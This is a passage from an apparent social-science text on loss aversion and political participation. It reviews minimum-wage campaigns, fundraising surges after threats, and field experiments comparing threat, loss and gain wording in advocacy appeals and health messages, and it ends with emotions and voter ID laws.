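Low-paid workers have sometimes organized on a large scale for a higher minimum wage. In November 2012, about 200 fast-food workers in New York City walked off the job and demanded $15 an hour and a union. Their campaign, the Fight for $15, spread to hundreds of cities.

The strikers' demand for $15 an hour is hard to explain by loss aversion. About $7.75 would have restored the purchasing power of July 2009. Even the federal minimum of 1968, the highest ever in real terms, was worth about $10.60 in 2012 money. The strikers wanted far more than minimum-wage workers had ever had, which makes the campaign look like mobilization for a gain. Many of them might have said that their work was worth $15, and Passarelli and Tabellini's model would then count their lower pay as a shortfall. But unless someone had measured what the workers considered a fair wage before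 the protest, researchers would be choosing the reference point afterward.

Organization was clearly important. Galvin and Hacker note that the Service Employees International Union organized and funded the campaign, although most of the people it mobilized did not belong to a union. They see the campaign as an adaptation to another case of drift, in which federal labor law stayed much the same while private-sector unions collapsed. Unable to change that law, worker groups turned to state and local governments, which can set their own minimum wages.

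State ballot measures have been the most effective of these workarounds. In November 2020 nearly 61 percent of Florida voters approved a gradual increase to $15, while Donald Trump carried the state with 51 percent, so many people must have voted for both. The measures do not always pass, and California voters narrowly rejected an $18 minimum in 2024. Still, the results make it hard to argue that people are indifferent to a missing raise. But voting for a proposal that someone else put on a ballot people were already filling in takes much less effort than starting a campaign, so these votes are better evidence about opinion than about mobilization.

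Many of the same measures also index the wage, raising it automatically each year with prices. Workers come to expect the yearly increase, as pensioners did after Congress tied Social Security to prices. Indexing also means that opponents can no longer lower the wage's real value by doing nothing. If Congress had indexed the minimum in 2009, it would now be about $11.36, and opponents who wanted it at $7.25 would have to vote for a 36 percent cut.

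Missouri has come closest to testing this. In 2024, voters there approved a measure that raised the minimum to $15 and indexed it to prices from 2027. The state legislature repealed the indexing the following year, so legislators had to vote for the kind of erosion that happens to the federal minimum when Congress does nothing. Their bill also repealed the measure's paid sick leave, which was the subject of most of the public argument. Workers would lose the sick leave within months, whereas the end of indexing would cost them nothing until prices had risen.

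## Threat and opportunity in advocacy groups' appeals

An advocacy group that wants people to notice a slow loss, such as the erosion of the minimum wage, has to tell them about it, usually in a message that also asks for money. Fundraisers tend to think bad news helps. M+R, a consulting firm that collected data from 180 nonprofits for its 2026 report, lists "emergencies drive response" among the few constants of online fundraising.

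That belief combines two claims. The first is that people give and join more when something they value is in danger, which records of donations and membership support fairly well. The second is that a message stressing danger will get more people to act than one stressing hope. Experimenters who sent both kinds of message to randomly chosen people have found little evidence for this second claim.

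### Joining in threatening times

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested farmers would leave it to others to lobby for a subsidy, since they would get it whether or not they paid dues. He thought groups kept members largely by selling them things like insurance. But Hansen (1985), in *The Political Economy of Group Membership*, argued that people will pay for a shared benefit when times are threatening. Changes in the membership of the Farm Bureau, the League of Women Voters and the Home Builders fitted this prediction.

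Hansen's evidence is suggestive, but it may not concern policy threats. According to Wikisum's *Hansen*, another set of study notes, the key result was that subsidies were associated with higher membership when incomes were low. Farmers' incomes can fall even when no one has proposed cutting subsidies. Membership totals also can't show whether people joined because they were worried or because a recruiter called.

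### Surges after a defeat

In the week after Donald Trump's election in 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends constitutional rights in court, received about 120,000 donations worth over $7.2 million. After Barack Obama's re-election in 2012, it had received 354 donations worth $27,800. Fortune (2018) reported that the ACLU's membership grew from 400,000 to 1.84 million in the 15 months after Trump won.

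In *Was the 'Trump Bump' a One-Time Phenomenon for Charities?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2019), Michael Conklin and Renee Foshee used the tax filings of 37 liberal and conservative nonprofits to compare contributions in four election years with those in the year before each.

| Election | Groups aligned with the loser | Groups aligned with the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | +40.5% | +4.3% |
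| 2008 | +23% | −11% |
| 2012 | +12% | +4% |
| 2016 | +155% | −9% |

Contributions to groups on the losing side rose by about 58 percent on average, or about 25 percent excluding 2016. For groups on the winning side, the election was a policy opportunity, and their contributions hardly changed on average. Both sides' supporters had heard the same news, so publicity about the election can't by itself explain the gap.

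The gap was widest in 2016, when the result surprised most people, and narrowest in 2012, when it did not. This fits Kőszegi and Rabin's proposal that people judge a result against what they expected. But four elections are very few, and a surprising result also gets more coverage. The figures are totals for the calendar year, so they include ten months of giving before the election.

Donations to some groups can surge without an increase in total giving. ThinkAdvisor's *Women Drove Rage Giving After 2016 Election* (2018) describes a study by the Women's Philanthropy Institute, which found that overall donations just after the 2016 vote were lower than expected for a year without a national election. The shortfall was concentrated among men. Some of the ACLU's new donations may have replaced gifts to other charities.

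The donors also were not always the people under threat. Pedroza, Potochnick and Santillano (2025), in *The 2016 United States Election and Financial Support to Migrant-Serving Legal-Aid Organizations*, examined groups that give immigrants free or low-cost legal help. According to Gaskell's summary in *Nonprofits and Public Support*, contributions to these groups were 4 to 11 percentage points higher with the election. Presumably few of the donors faced deportation themselves. Most may have felt that Trump threatened their values, or sympathized with those at risk, but they were not protecting a benefit of their own.

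Public broadcasting in 2025 fits loss aversion better, because listeners stood to lose a service they already used. That July, Congress took back $1.1 billion it had set aside for public radio and television. CDP's *A New Donor Study in Near-Real Time* (2025) reports that stations gained 61 percent more new donors from January to August than in the same months of 2024. KAXE, a rural station that had lost about $200,000, raised $162,000 in a drive that would normally bring in about $20,000, according to Nieman Reports' *Rural Stations Seek Support in the Wake of Federal Cuts*.

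In NPR's *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*, a fundraiser for South Dakota's public stations says some of the giving began before Congress voted, so those donors were reacting to a loss they expected. But giving to a radio station is only loosely political. A donor to KAXE could directly replace part of the missing money without changing any politician's mind, which makes the gift much more useful than a letter to a senator.

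Surges in donations also fade. After 2016, the extra giving continued through 2017 and leveled off in 2018, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *2 Years Later, Fundraising’s ‘Trump Bump’ May Have Stopped Growing*. A year after the public media cuts, the president of KCRW in Los Angeles told NPR that donations were drifting back down. Most first-time donors do not give again the next year. In M+R's data, nonprofits kept 24 percent of new online donors, compared with 66 percent of those who had already given in more than one year.

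These records cannot show how much of a surge was a reaction to the threat, because the threat, the news coverage and the request for money reached people within days of each other. The ACLU sent out appeals within hours of the 2016 result, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Effect* (2016), and new donors to public media increased most when federal funding was in the news. Someone who gave to the ACLU that November may have feared for civil liberties, or may have seen its name on television and remembered meaning to join.

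A threat works partly through publicity, since people can't react to a bill they have never heard of. But publicity can also bring in money without any threat, by reminding people that a group exists. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare similar people who hear equally often from the same group but about different prospects.

### Nine thousand letters in Ohio

Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick tested threat and opportunity appeals in letters about abortion. In earlier surveys about the environment and gun control, they and their colleagues had found that people who perceived a policy threat gave more money to interest groups, or said they would. Perceiving a policy opportunity made no reliable difference. The effect of threat was stronger among people with higher incomes and those who cared more about the issue. The researchers expected threat to motivate people more than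 opportunity, partly because of prospect theory and partly because people who hear that powerful allies are already working for a change may leave the work to them.

Surveys of this kind can confuse cause and effect, because people who give to a group then receive its mail about threats. Miller and Krosnick (2004), in *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, therefore measured actual donations. They worked with the Ohio branch of NARAL, an abortion-rights group, and randomly selected 9,000 nonmembers, all women registered as Democrats, from six zip codes where NARAL had many members.

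Each woman got one of three letters. All three asked her to join NARAL and to sign a postcard, which NARAL would deliver, urging President Bill Clinton to support abortion rights. The threat letter added that powerful members of Congress were trying to restrict abortion, and that women would lose rights if they succeeded. The opportunity letter added that powerful members of Congress were trying to remove restrictions, and that women would gain rights if they succeeded. Both letters referred to real bills. The control letter mentioned neither the threat nor the opportunity.

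The post office returned 1,322 letters, which left 7,678.

| Letter | Delivered | Donors | Postcards returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2,589 | 6 (0.23%) | 28 (1.08%) |
| Threat | 2,530 | 11 (0.43%) | 23 (0.91%) |
| Opportunity | 2,559 | 10 (0.39%) | 39 (1.52%) |

Miller and Krosnick concluded that threat increased donations and opportunity did not, but the threat and opportunity letters differed by only one donor. The threat letter drew 11 donors and the control letter 6. That difference reached only the 10 percent significance level, in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. In a simple two-sided comparison, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five if the two letters were equally effective.

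The pattern was reversed for postcards. The opportunity letter produced more than the control letter, though the difference was again significant only at the 10 percent level, and the threat letter produced the fewest. The widest gap in the experiment was between the 39 postcards for opportunity and the 23 for threat. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, so the best-supported difference between threat and opportunity in this experiment favors opportunity.

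The researchers suggest that people chose the action that suited the situation. Someone who learns that Congress may restrict abortion might pay a lobbying group to fight back, while someone who learns that Congress may expand access might encourage a friendly president to help. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. It also fits poorly with the politics of the time. In 1996 and 1997, Clinton had vetoed bans on one of the procedures named in the threat letter, so a postcard thanking him for holding firm would have been a sensible response to the threat.

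The letters also did not compare a loss with an equal gain. One threatened bill would have banned nearly all abortions, while the hoped-for bills covered matters such as waiting periods and insurance coverage. If anything, this difference should have favored the threat letter. The control letter was hardly neutral, since it opened by telling women that a safe abortion was harder to get than at any time since 1973, when the Supreme Court established a right to abortion.

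Miller and Krosnick think their experiment probably understates the effect of threat, because NARAL had written to these women many times before and they had never joined. Some may have had what the researchers call "threat fatigue", having heard too many urgent warnings to believe another. Such fatigue would also make threats less useful to a group that relies on them every month.

An experiment of this size, with so few donors, could not have shown whether threat or opportunity appeals work better. If the true donation rates were the ones observed, researchers would need to send more than 300,000 letters of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

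### Calls to voters and to a governor

Phone calls persuade more people than letters to strangers, so differences between messages are easier to detect. Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson (2019) ran four field experiments with live callers for *Do Negatively Framed Messages Motivate Political Participation?* They expected negative scripts to do better because loss frames had often worked in laboratory studies of opinions and health.

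The first experiment took place in four states on the weekend before the 2010 election. Callers asked people to get involved either "so that we can improve the economy and enjoy clean air and clean water" or to avoid job loss and protect clean air and water. The researchers then checked public records to see who had voted.

In the other three, callers for an environmental group told likely supporters that their governor wanted to weaken a pollution rule and offered to connect them to the governor's office immediately. One was about a rule limiting carbon pollution. The other two, in January and April, used the same scripts about a rule requiring oil and gas companies to dispose of toxic waste safely. Callers using the negative script warned that without the rule the water was at risk of "irreversible contamination", while those using the positive script said that a strong rule would keep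 the water clean and safe.

| Action requested | People reached | Acted after negative script | Acted after positive script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, November 2010 | 17,117 | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Call about carbon rule, December 2011 | 1,040 | 19.3% | 20.8% |
| Call about waste rule, January 2012 | 974 | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Call about waste rule, April 2012 | 2,057 | 23.3% | 22.9% |

Only the January result was statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment on twice as many people from the same list. They suspect the January result was due to chance. Across all four experiments, the negative scripts did better by an average of 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. These results are consistent with a small advantage for negative wording, but they rule out one anywhere near the two-to-one ratio that a careless reading of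 the loss-aversion coefficient might suggest.

These experiments tested the effect of wording, not of threat. In both scripts about the carbon rule, callers said the governor wanted to overturn it, and in both waste scripts they said she might dismantle the rule. Everyone who answered therefore heard of a policy threat, and over a fifth of them agreed to speak to a governor's office, which most people never do. Without a group that faced no threat, we can't tell whether they agreed because of the threat or because a friendly caller offered to put them through. The results show only that dwelling on the loss added little once people knew about it.

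### When talk of a loss puts people off

Levine and Kline (2019), in *Loss-Framed Arguments Can Stifle Political Activism*, found that an appeal with a loss message can do worse than one without it. Their working paper, *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement?*, gives the details. In May 2016, they and a national environmental group emailed 100,708 women over 30 on the mailing list of Care2, an online activism site, asking them to sign a petition for clean energy. A third of the women got only that request. Another third also read that climate change would harm people's health, and the rest also read that clean energy would improve it.

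The plain request drew 321 signatures, the message about harm 269 and the message about benefits 366. The harm message did significantly worse than the plain request. The benefits message did better, but the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The gap between the two health messages was very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the clearest result in any of these experiments. The environmental group had expected the harm message to do better than the benefits message.

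Levine and Kline think that talk of a loss can remind people how little they have to spare. Reading about asthma and heatstroke may make a woman caring for a sick parent worry more about climate change. But it also reminds her how little time and energy she has, so she feels less able to give any to a campaign. On this view, whether people take part in politics depends partly on how much income, free time and health they feel they have when someone asks.

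The email experiment could not test this because nobody knew which of the women had health problems. Levine and Kline therefore showed similar messages to 526 people in an online survey and offered to sign them up for the mailing list of 350.org, a climate campaign. About 41 percent of participants had had a health emergency in the past year, or had a family member who did. In that group, 34.9 percent signed up after the control message, 18.2 percent after the loss message and 36.8 percent after the gain message, even though the loss message seemed to make them slightly more concerned about climate change. The loss message did not reduce sign-up among everyone else, where the rates were 18.8 percent after the control message, 25.2 percent after the loss message and 32.3 percent after the gain message.

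This pattern is neat but rests on few people. If the three groups were about equal in size, the fall from 34.9 to 18.2 percent among people with a recent emergency is a drop from about 25 sign-ups to 13. After the control message, these people also signed up at nearly twice the rate of other participants, which Levine and Kline could not explain. An unusually high starting point would exaggerate the fall. The proposed mechanism is also odd in one respect, because signing a petition takes a few seconds, which even an exhausted person can spare.

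The theory appears to clash with Campbell's finding that the poorest pensioners complained most about their Social Security payments. Levine and Kline respond that the pensioners had a benefit a politician could take away, whereas people with a sick relative were already dealing with poor health, the subject of the message. A threat to cut a pension gives its recipient a clear reason to write to Congress, but a warning that climate change is bad for the lungs adds to a tired caregiver's worries, and signing a petition will not relieve her fatigue.

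### A threat and a letter about one

In 2022, NARAL's donations rose by 1,400 percent within 24 hours of the news about *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling the Supreme Court overturned that year, according to Snopes' *'Rage Giving'* (2022). In the Ohio experiment, NARAL's warning about Congress had brought in five more donors than a letter without it. The two results are compatible, because random assignment changed only what one organization mentioned on one day, not the threat itself. The bills in Congress were the same for every woman in those six zip codes, and some of the women who got the control letter must have known about them already.

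That organization also had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Groups have freely used alarm to raise money, as with the "fright mail" that worried senators in the 1980s, and people learn to discount it. Nonprofits in M+R's study also sent each subscriber an average of 50 emails in 2025, 31 of them appeals for money, as NonProfit PRO's *M+R Benchmarks 2026* reports. About one fundraising email in 2,000 led to a gift, according to TrueSense's *What the 2026 M+R Benchmarks Reveal About Nonprofit Fundraising*. When a court ruling or an election result causes the alarm, people hear about it from news outlets and friends who are not asking them for anything.

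A real threat also changes what other people do. After the 2016 election, someone who gave to the ACLU could see that thousands of others were giving too, which makes a small gift seem much more worthwhile to anyone prone to the "voter's illusion" that Quattrone and Tversky described. The threat also gave the ACLU something specific to spend the money on. Fox News' *ACLU is seeing a Trump-era surge in members and donations* reported that the group raised $24 million in two days when Trump banned travelers from seven mainly Muslim countries in January 2017. At the time, the ACLU was fighting the administration over the limits of presidential power.

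Real threats may make appeals work better. In most years, groups send more email and each message does slightly worse, a vice president at M+R said in a webinar covered by NonProfit PRO. In 2025 groups again sent more, but results held steady or improved. That year, two-thirds of the government-funded groups in the study reported getting less public money. But even a real threat can become less effective over time. Before Trump's second inauguration, some immigrant advocates told Mercury News reporter Melecio-Zambrano that support was weaker than it had been after 2016, although Trump had again promised a crackdown.

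During the next surge in donations, an advocacy group could withhold its appeals from a random tenth of its mailing list for a week. Donations from those people would show how much the threat and the news coverage raise without a request, and comparing them with donations from everyone else would show how much the appeals add. To separate the effect of the threat from that of the coverage, the group would have to repeat the test after a victory that received just as much coverage. Few fundraisers would agree to withhold appeals when donations are at their highest in years.

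## Loss and gain wording in health messages: the 84-country COVID-19 experiment

Only a few field experiments have compared loss and gain wording in advocacy groups' appeals, but health researchers have compared them hundreds of times, in messages about sunscreen, exercise, vaccines and cancer tests. If a warning of loss motivates people much more than a promise of gain, this research should show it. In 2020 psychologists tested both wordings of COVID-19 advice in 84 countries, and found that the loss wording made people more anxious but changed almost nothing else.

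### Two kinds of framing

The most famous framing experiment also concerned a disease, but it tested how wording affects the choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 Americans. One group chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain program. A second group chose between the same two programs, described by the number of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In the second group, 78 percent chose the gamble.

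The flattening of the value function can produce this reversal alone, so the reversal is not evidence of loss aversion. Suppose the exponent of 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated for money also applied to lives, and people weighted each outcome by its stated probability. Saving 200 people for certain would have a value of 106, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 a value of 93, so the certain program looks better. When people count deaths instead, 400 certain deaths are a loss of 195 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is a loss of 186. Loss aversion multiplies both losses by the same coefficient, so the gamble looks less bad whether the coefficient is 1 (no loss aversion) or 2.25.

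Health messages usually stress either the benefit of doing something or the harm of not doing it, without presenting a gamble or giving odds. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, give the example of telling people that a drug will protect them from malaria, or that without it they will be unprotected. Loss aversion seems to predict that these messages will have different effects, since the harm of skipping the drug should weigh more than the equal benefit of taking it. But many experiments that compare such messages use two that convey different ideas, so a difference in their effects may have nothing to do with losses and gains.

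### The COVID-19 experiment

Dorison, Lerner and colleagues collected answers from 15,929 people in 48 languages between April and September 2020 for *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety with little-to-no concomitant benefits* (2022). About a third came from survey panels that roughly matched national populations, and a worldwide network of psychology laboratories recruited the rest. The average participant was 34 years old.

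All participants read four recommendations adapted from the World Health Organization: stay home, avoid unnecessary shopping, wear a mask in public, and isolate completely after exposure to the virus. The researchers randomly varied the accompanying message. The gain message began "There is so much to gain" and said that people who followed the steps could protect themselves and others. The loss message began "There is so much to lose" and said that people who did not follow them could endanger themselves and others. Each message had three slightly different versions so that the result would not depend on a single phrase. The gain or loss wording appeared above every recommendation and again in the instructions for the questions that followed.

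| Outcome | Effect of loss wording, compared with gain wording | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to follow the advice (1–7) | +0.03 | 0.03 |
| Support for leaving decisions to individuals (1–7) | +0.01 | 0.004 |
| Support for stronger government measures (1–7) | +0.04 | 0.03 |
| Wanted more information about COVID-19 | −1.2 percentage points | −0.008 |
| Anxiety (1–5) | +0.28 | 0.25 |

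Only the effect on anxiety was statistically significant. It was about the same across countries and versions of the message, and it appeared in all 162 analyses the researchers tried. It was also larger than the 0.20-point difference in anxiety between people who reported personal exposure to the virus and people who did not. But average anxiety was in the lower half of the scale for both the loss group (2.58) and the gain group (2.30), and the researchers measured it right after people read the message, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

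The experiment was a weak test of intentions because the average answer was 6.47 out of 7, which left little room for improvement. That cannot explain the results for policy, since support averaged 3.46 for leaving decisions to individuals and 5.67 for government measures. Inattention does not explain them either, because the results were similar without the quarter or so of participants who could not pick out the message they had read.

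The question about further information came closest to measuring behavior, though answering "yes" took almost no effort. Loss wording slightly reduced the share who said yes. The reduction was significant in 80 percent of the alternative analyses, but always smaller than 4 percentage points. As with Levine and Kline's petition, there is no sign that stressing harm led more people to act.

The emotional effect fits earlier research. *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?* (Nabi et al., 2020) pooled 25 studies and found that loss wording raised negative emotions by 0.22 standard deviations, while gain wording raised positive emotions by 0.31. The negative emotions may not include much anger. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), another meta-analysis, found no significant difference in anger between the two wordings, though only six comparisons measured it.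 The type of negative emotion could matter for politics, since anger and anxiety may affect participation differently.

### Gain for prevention, loss for detection

In 1997 the psychologists Alexander Rothman and Peter Salovey proposed that gain wording should work better for prevention, and loss wording for detecting disease. They drew on the disease problem, in which people preferred the safe option when they thought about gains and the risky one when they thought about losses. Putting on sunscreen is a safe way to keep healthy skin, whereas a mammogram can feel risky because it might find a tumor.

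The disease problem is a questionable guide to medical decisions. A woman deciding whether to have a mammogram does not choose between a certain outcome and a gamble with known odds. Skipping the test lets her avoid hearing bad news that day, but it is hardly the safe option for her health.

The evidence weakly supports the theory. O'Keefe and Jensen (2009), in *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages*, pooled 53 studies of disease detection and found that loss wording was more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.04. If half of all readers went for a test, this would mean about 52 percent of those who read loss wording and 48 percent of those who read gain wording. The difference was statistically significant but too small to be of much use to a clinic.

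Gallagher and Updegraff (2011), in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, analyzed behavior separately from attitudes and intentions. Across 94 studies, gain wording did better than loss wording at encouraging preventive behavior, with a correlation of 0.083. By the same conversion, that is about 54 percent for gain wording against 46 percent for loss wording. They found no difference in attitudes or intentions, or in detection behavior.

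Even for prevention, the advantage of gain wording is uncertain. Gallagher and Updegraff thought it was clearest for skin cancer prevention, smoking and exercise, but O'Keefe and Wu (2012), in *Gain-Framed Messages Do Not Motivate Sun Protection*, found no significant difference across 33 comparisons on skin cancer. *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) found none across 32 comparisons on vaccines. *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials on inactive adults. Gain wording was slightly better at getting people to exercise, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the researchers rated the evidence as low in certainty. Gain wording also had no clear advantage in the COVID-19 experiment, where the advice was about prevention.

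Defenders of framing have long argued that the averages hide larger effects. In *The Effectiveness of Gain-Framed Messages for Encouraging Disease Prevention Behavior* (2007), Salovey, Rothman and Amy Latimer responded to an early review by O'Keefe and Jensen by pointing to newer ways of making such messages work. Matching the message to the audience is an obvious possibility, but the search for conditions that produce larger effects has not gone well. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 30 choices in writing persuasive messages, such as whether to tell a story or use humor. Across 165 comparisons of gain and loss wording, covering 50,780 people, the average correlation was 0.016 in favor of gain, a difference of less than two people in a hundred.

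They also estimated the range in which a new study's result would probably fall. For gain and loss wording, that range ran from a correlation of 0.15 in favor of loss to 0.18 in favor of gain. So a campaign may well find that one wording works noticeably better, but it can't tell in advance which. Across all 30 choices, specifying one or two conditions, such as the type of audience, rarely made it possible to predict the better option.

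Researchers still take seriously the idea that culture affects whether loss or gain wording works better. *Effects of Positive-Negative Message Framing on Health-Related Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors*, a preprint that pools 1,027 results from 350 studies, reports that loss wording did better among people from collectivist cultures and outside white Western populations. The difference was nearly 0.3 standard deviations, which would be substantial for this field. In Western samples, gain wording may have had a slight advantage. But the effects in the COVID-19 experiment hardly varied between countries, and gain wording did slightly better in *Willingness and influencing factors of herpes zoster vaccination intention among Chinese residents*, a study of the shingles vaccine. The cultural difference may depend on the kind of behavior, or further studies may not confirm it.

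Health messages can work even when the choice between gain and loss wording makes little difference. O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that if two messages both work well, the difference between them will still be small. In *Evaluating gain and loss-framed mobile messaging to improve maternal health service uptake*, a trial of text messages in Ethiopia, women's knowledge and attitudes improved, and gain and loss wording had broadly similar effects.

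### Opinions about policy

Messages about losses have been more persuasive in experiments on policy opinions. In *Changing Minds*, Cobb and Kuklinski (1997) gave people arguments for and against the North American Free Trade Agreement and health care reform, and measured their opinions three times. Arguments against the policies generally changed opinions more than arguments for them. Loss aversion could explain this result, but so could negativity bias or status quo bias.

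Arceneaux (2012), in *Cognitive Biases and the Strength of Political Arguments*, dealt with part of this problem by pairing loss and gain arguments with different positions. Loss arguments beat gain arguments whichever position they supported, so the result was not just a preference for saying no. They worked especially well on people the researchers had first made anxious. In a later summary, *How Human Evolution Shapes our Response to Politics* (2014), Arceneaux acknowledged that loss arguments will not always win, but thought they could be powerful when people are already worried, for instance about the economy.

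A study on Social Security gives a better idea of the size of such effects. Jerit (2009), in *How Predictive Appeals Affect Policy Opinions*, surveyed 1,154 Americans about letting workers invest some of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, which President Bush had promoted in 2005. Some read that they could end up with less money for retirement, some that they could end up with more, and some read both claims. The study scored their support for the policy from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

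| Claims read | Average support |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| Less money | 0.41 |
| More money | 0.53 |
| Less money, then more money | 0.42 |
| More money, then less money | 0.45 |

Promising a gain shifted opinion twice as far as warning of a loss, the opposite of what loss aversion would suggest. But each group was small, so each shift had a margin of error of about 0.08. When people read both claims, the warning seemed to cancel the promise's effect while keeping nearly all of its own. That pattern fits loss aversion better, though 0.42 and 0.45 are too close to tell apart.

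Jerit also found that such claims work largely by changing what people expect to happen, so they are poor evidence of how heavily people weigh losses. A worker who weighs losses and gains equally still has a good reason to oppose a private account once convinced that it would lose money.

Sahn and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of wording by describing identical facts in two ways. Their survey of American adults covered drinking water, high school achievement, marine pollution and access to hospitals. People were more worried and angry when they read what share of Americans had a bad outcome, such as unsafe water, than when they read what share had a good one. They also thought the problem was more serious and deserved more government attention. But they were no more likely to support a policy described as reducing the bad outcome than the same policy described as increasing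 the good one.

The extra concern may be reasonable. People tend to quote failure rates when things are going badly and success rates when they are going well, so someone who doesn't know how much unsafe water is normal might take the negative wording as a hint that the figure is bad.

Effects on opinion also fade. Alexander Coppock's *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* follows up on several survey experiments, including two on free trade reported in its online appendix. A negative message lowered support by 0.14 points in one sample and 0.13 in the other, while a positive message had no clear effect in the first and, if anything, slightly lowered support in the second. When Coppock asked again later, the drops from the negative message had shrunk to 0.02 and 0.06. A campaign that relied on such a message would have to keep repeating it while its opponents made their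 own case.

### Why wording may not move a reference point

The results of the health experiments are compatible with people minding losses a great deal. Suppose Congress is about to cut a pensioner's monthly check from 1,000 dollars to 900, and a bill would prevent this. One letter says that with the bill the pensioner will keep 1,000 dollars, and another says that without it the pensioner will get only 900. If the pensioner compares both outcomes with the current check, then with either letter, keeping the check has a value of zero and the cut has a value of −130, using the 1992 estimates.

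The letters should have different effects only if the first one gets the pensioner to treat 900 dollars as the starting point. Keeping the full check would then look like a gain worth 58, and the bill would seem less important. But someone who has received 1,000 dollars every month for years is unlikely to start from 900, so prospect theory predicts little difference between the letters, even for a very loss-averse pensioner.

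The COVID-19 messages probably had the same limitation. Most people who read them were healthy, and even the gain message was about protecting their health. In prospect theory, staying healthy is no change for a healthy person, and catching the virus is a loss. One sentence at the top of a web page is unlikely to have changed how readers saw these outcomes, so readers of both messages may have had the same loss in mind.

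If this is right, wording should matter more when people have no settled reference point. Few people know what return to expect from a private retirement account or what share of households should have safe water, and wording had some effect on those questions. But these experiments did not measure reference points, and wording had no effect on support for policies in Sahn and colleagues' survey, which does not fully fit this explanation.

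For the same reason, successful loss messages are weaker evidence for loss aversion than they appear. A warning can change people's minds by telling them about a danger or making it seem more likely. To measure how strongly people respond to a loss itself, researchers have to compare people who stand to lose different amounts, as Campbell did with older Americans in the 1980s.

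## Anger, anxiety and enthusiasm: reactions to voter ID laws

Two people who face the same loss and mind it equally may still respond differently, with one writing to a senator while the other tries not to think about it. Political scientists attribute part of this difference to the emotions a threat arouses. In the COVID-19 experiment, loss wording made people more anxious but did not change what they intended to do, though anger may have a stronger effect.

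State laws that require voters to show identification are a useful case because people on each side can see a threat to their own political influence. Opponents think these laws keep poor and Black citizens from voting, while supporters think the laws stop illegal votes from canceling out legal ones.

### Why one threat can produce different emotions

Affective intelligence theory, which George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen set out in a 2000 book, proposes that two systems in the brain connect emotions with habits. The disposition system keeps people doing what they already do, and people feel enthusiasm or anger when it is active. The surveillance system monitors the surroundings for threats and produces anxiety when it detects one. Anxious people rely less on habit, look for information and reconsider. Phillips and Plutzer (2023) point out in *Reassessing the Effects of Emotions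 on Turnout* that this makes it hard to predict how anxiety will affect turnout. It could get a habitual nonvoter to the polls, but it could also make a habitual voter reconsider voting.

Appraisal theories explain emotions by how a person interprets an event. People get angry when something blocks a goal, they know who is to blame and they feel able to do something about it. They get anxious when they don't know what will happen and doubt that they can control it. They feel enthusiastic when things are going well. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and spend scarce resources on removing a threat, while anxiety may lead them to withdraw.

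Suppose a state starts to require photo ID to vote, which places the same burden on two women whose driver's licenses have expired. One thinks the governor's party passed the law to stop people like her from voting, and she knows she can get a new license in an afternoon. She will probably be angry and renew it. The other doesn't know if an expired license counts, and she fears that a poll worker will turn her away in front of her neighbors. She will probably be anxious and may stay home.

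A loss-aversion coefficient describes how much a loss hurts, but not which emotion it causes. Under appraisal theories, traceability also matters because people who can't connect a loss with a politician may still worry about it, but have nobody in government to be angry with.

### Does anger make people take part?

Political Science Now's *Feeling the 2020 election* summarizes the usual view that anxiety leads people to learn about politics, enthusiasm leads them to easy acts such as putting up a yard sign, and anger leads them to more demanding ones such as protesting or giving money. Much of the support for this view comes from *Election night's alright for fighting* (Valentino, Brader and colleagues, 2011). Participants wrote about something in the last presidential campaign that had made them angry, anxious or enthusiastic, then answered questions about wearing a campaign button, volunteering,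 attending a rally, talking to others and donating. According to the University of Michigan's announcement, *Anger motivates people to vote, study shows* (2011), anger raised participation by nearly a third, while anxiety and enthusiasm did not.

Valentino and colleagues also analyzed election surveys and found that in 2008, people who were angry about the state of the country participated more in the campaign. In surveys from 1980 to 2004, anger was associated with both acts that take little effort, such as wearing a button, and more demanding ones, such as working for a campaign, especially once the researchers accounted for people's skills and resources. The results for anxiety were less consistent. Fear did not predict participation in 2008, but it predicted it about as well as anger did in the older surveys, as Huber, Gerber and colleagues (2025) note in *Field Experiments Invoking Gloating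 Villains to Increase Voter Participation*.

None of the five activities in the experiment was voting, despite the announcement's title. Participants also reported their interest in the activities within minutes of recalling their anger, which is weak evidence of what they would do weeks later.

Phillips and Plutzer used official voting records instead. They surveyed 4,000 Americans between 3 and 15 months before the 2018 midterms and matched about 2,400 of them to the records. After they controlled for whether people had voted in 2016, worry predicted turnout, but the estimate for anger was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is nearly the reverse of the usual view that anger mobilizes people and worry does not.

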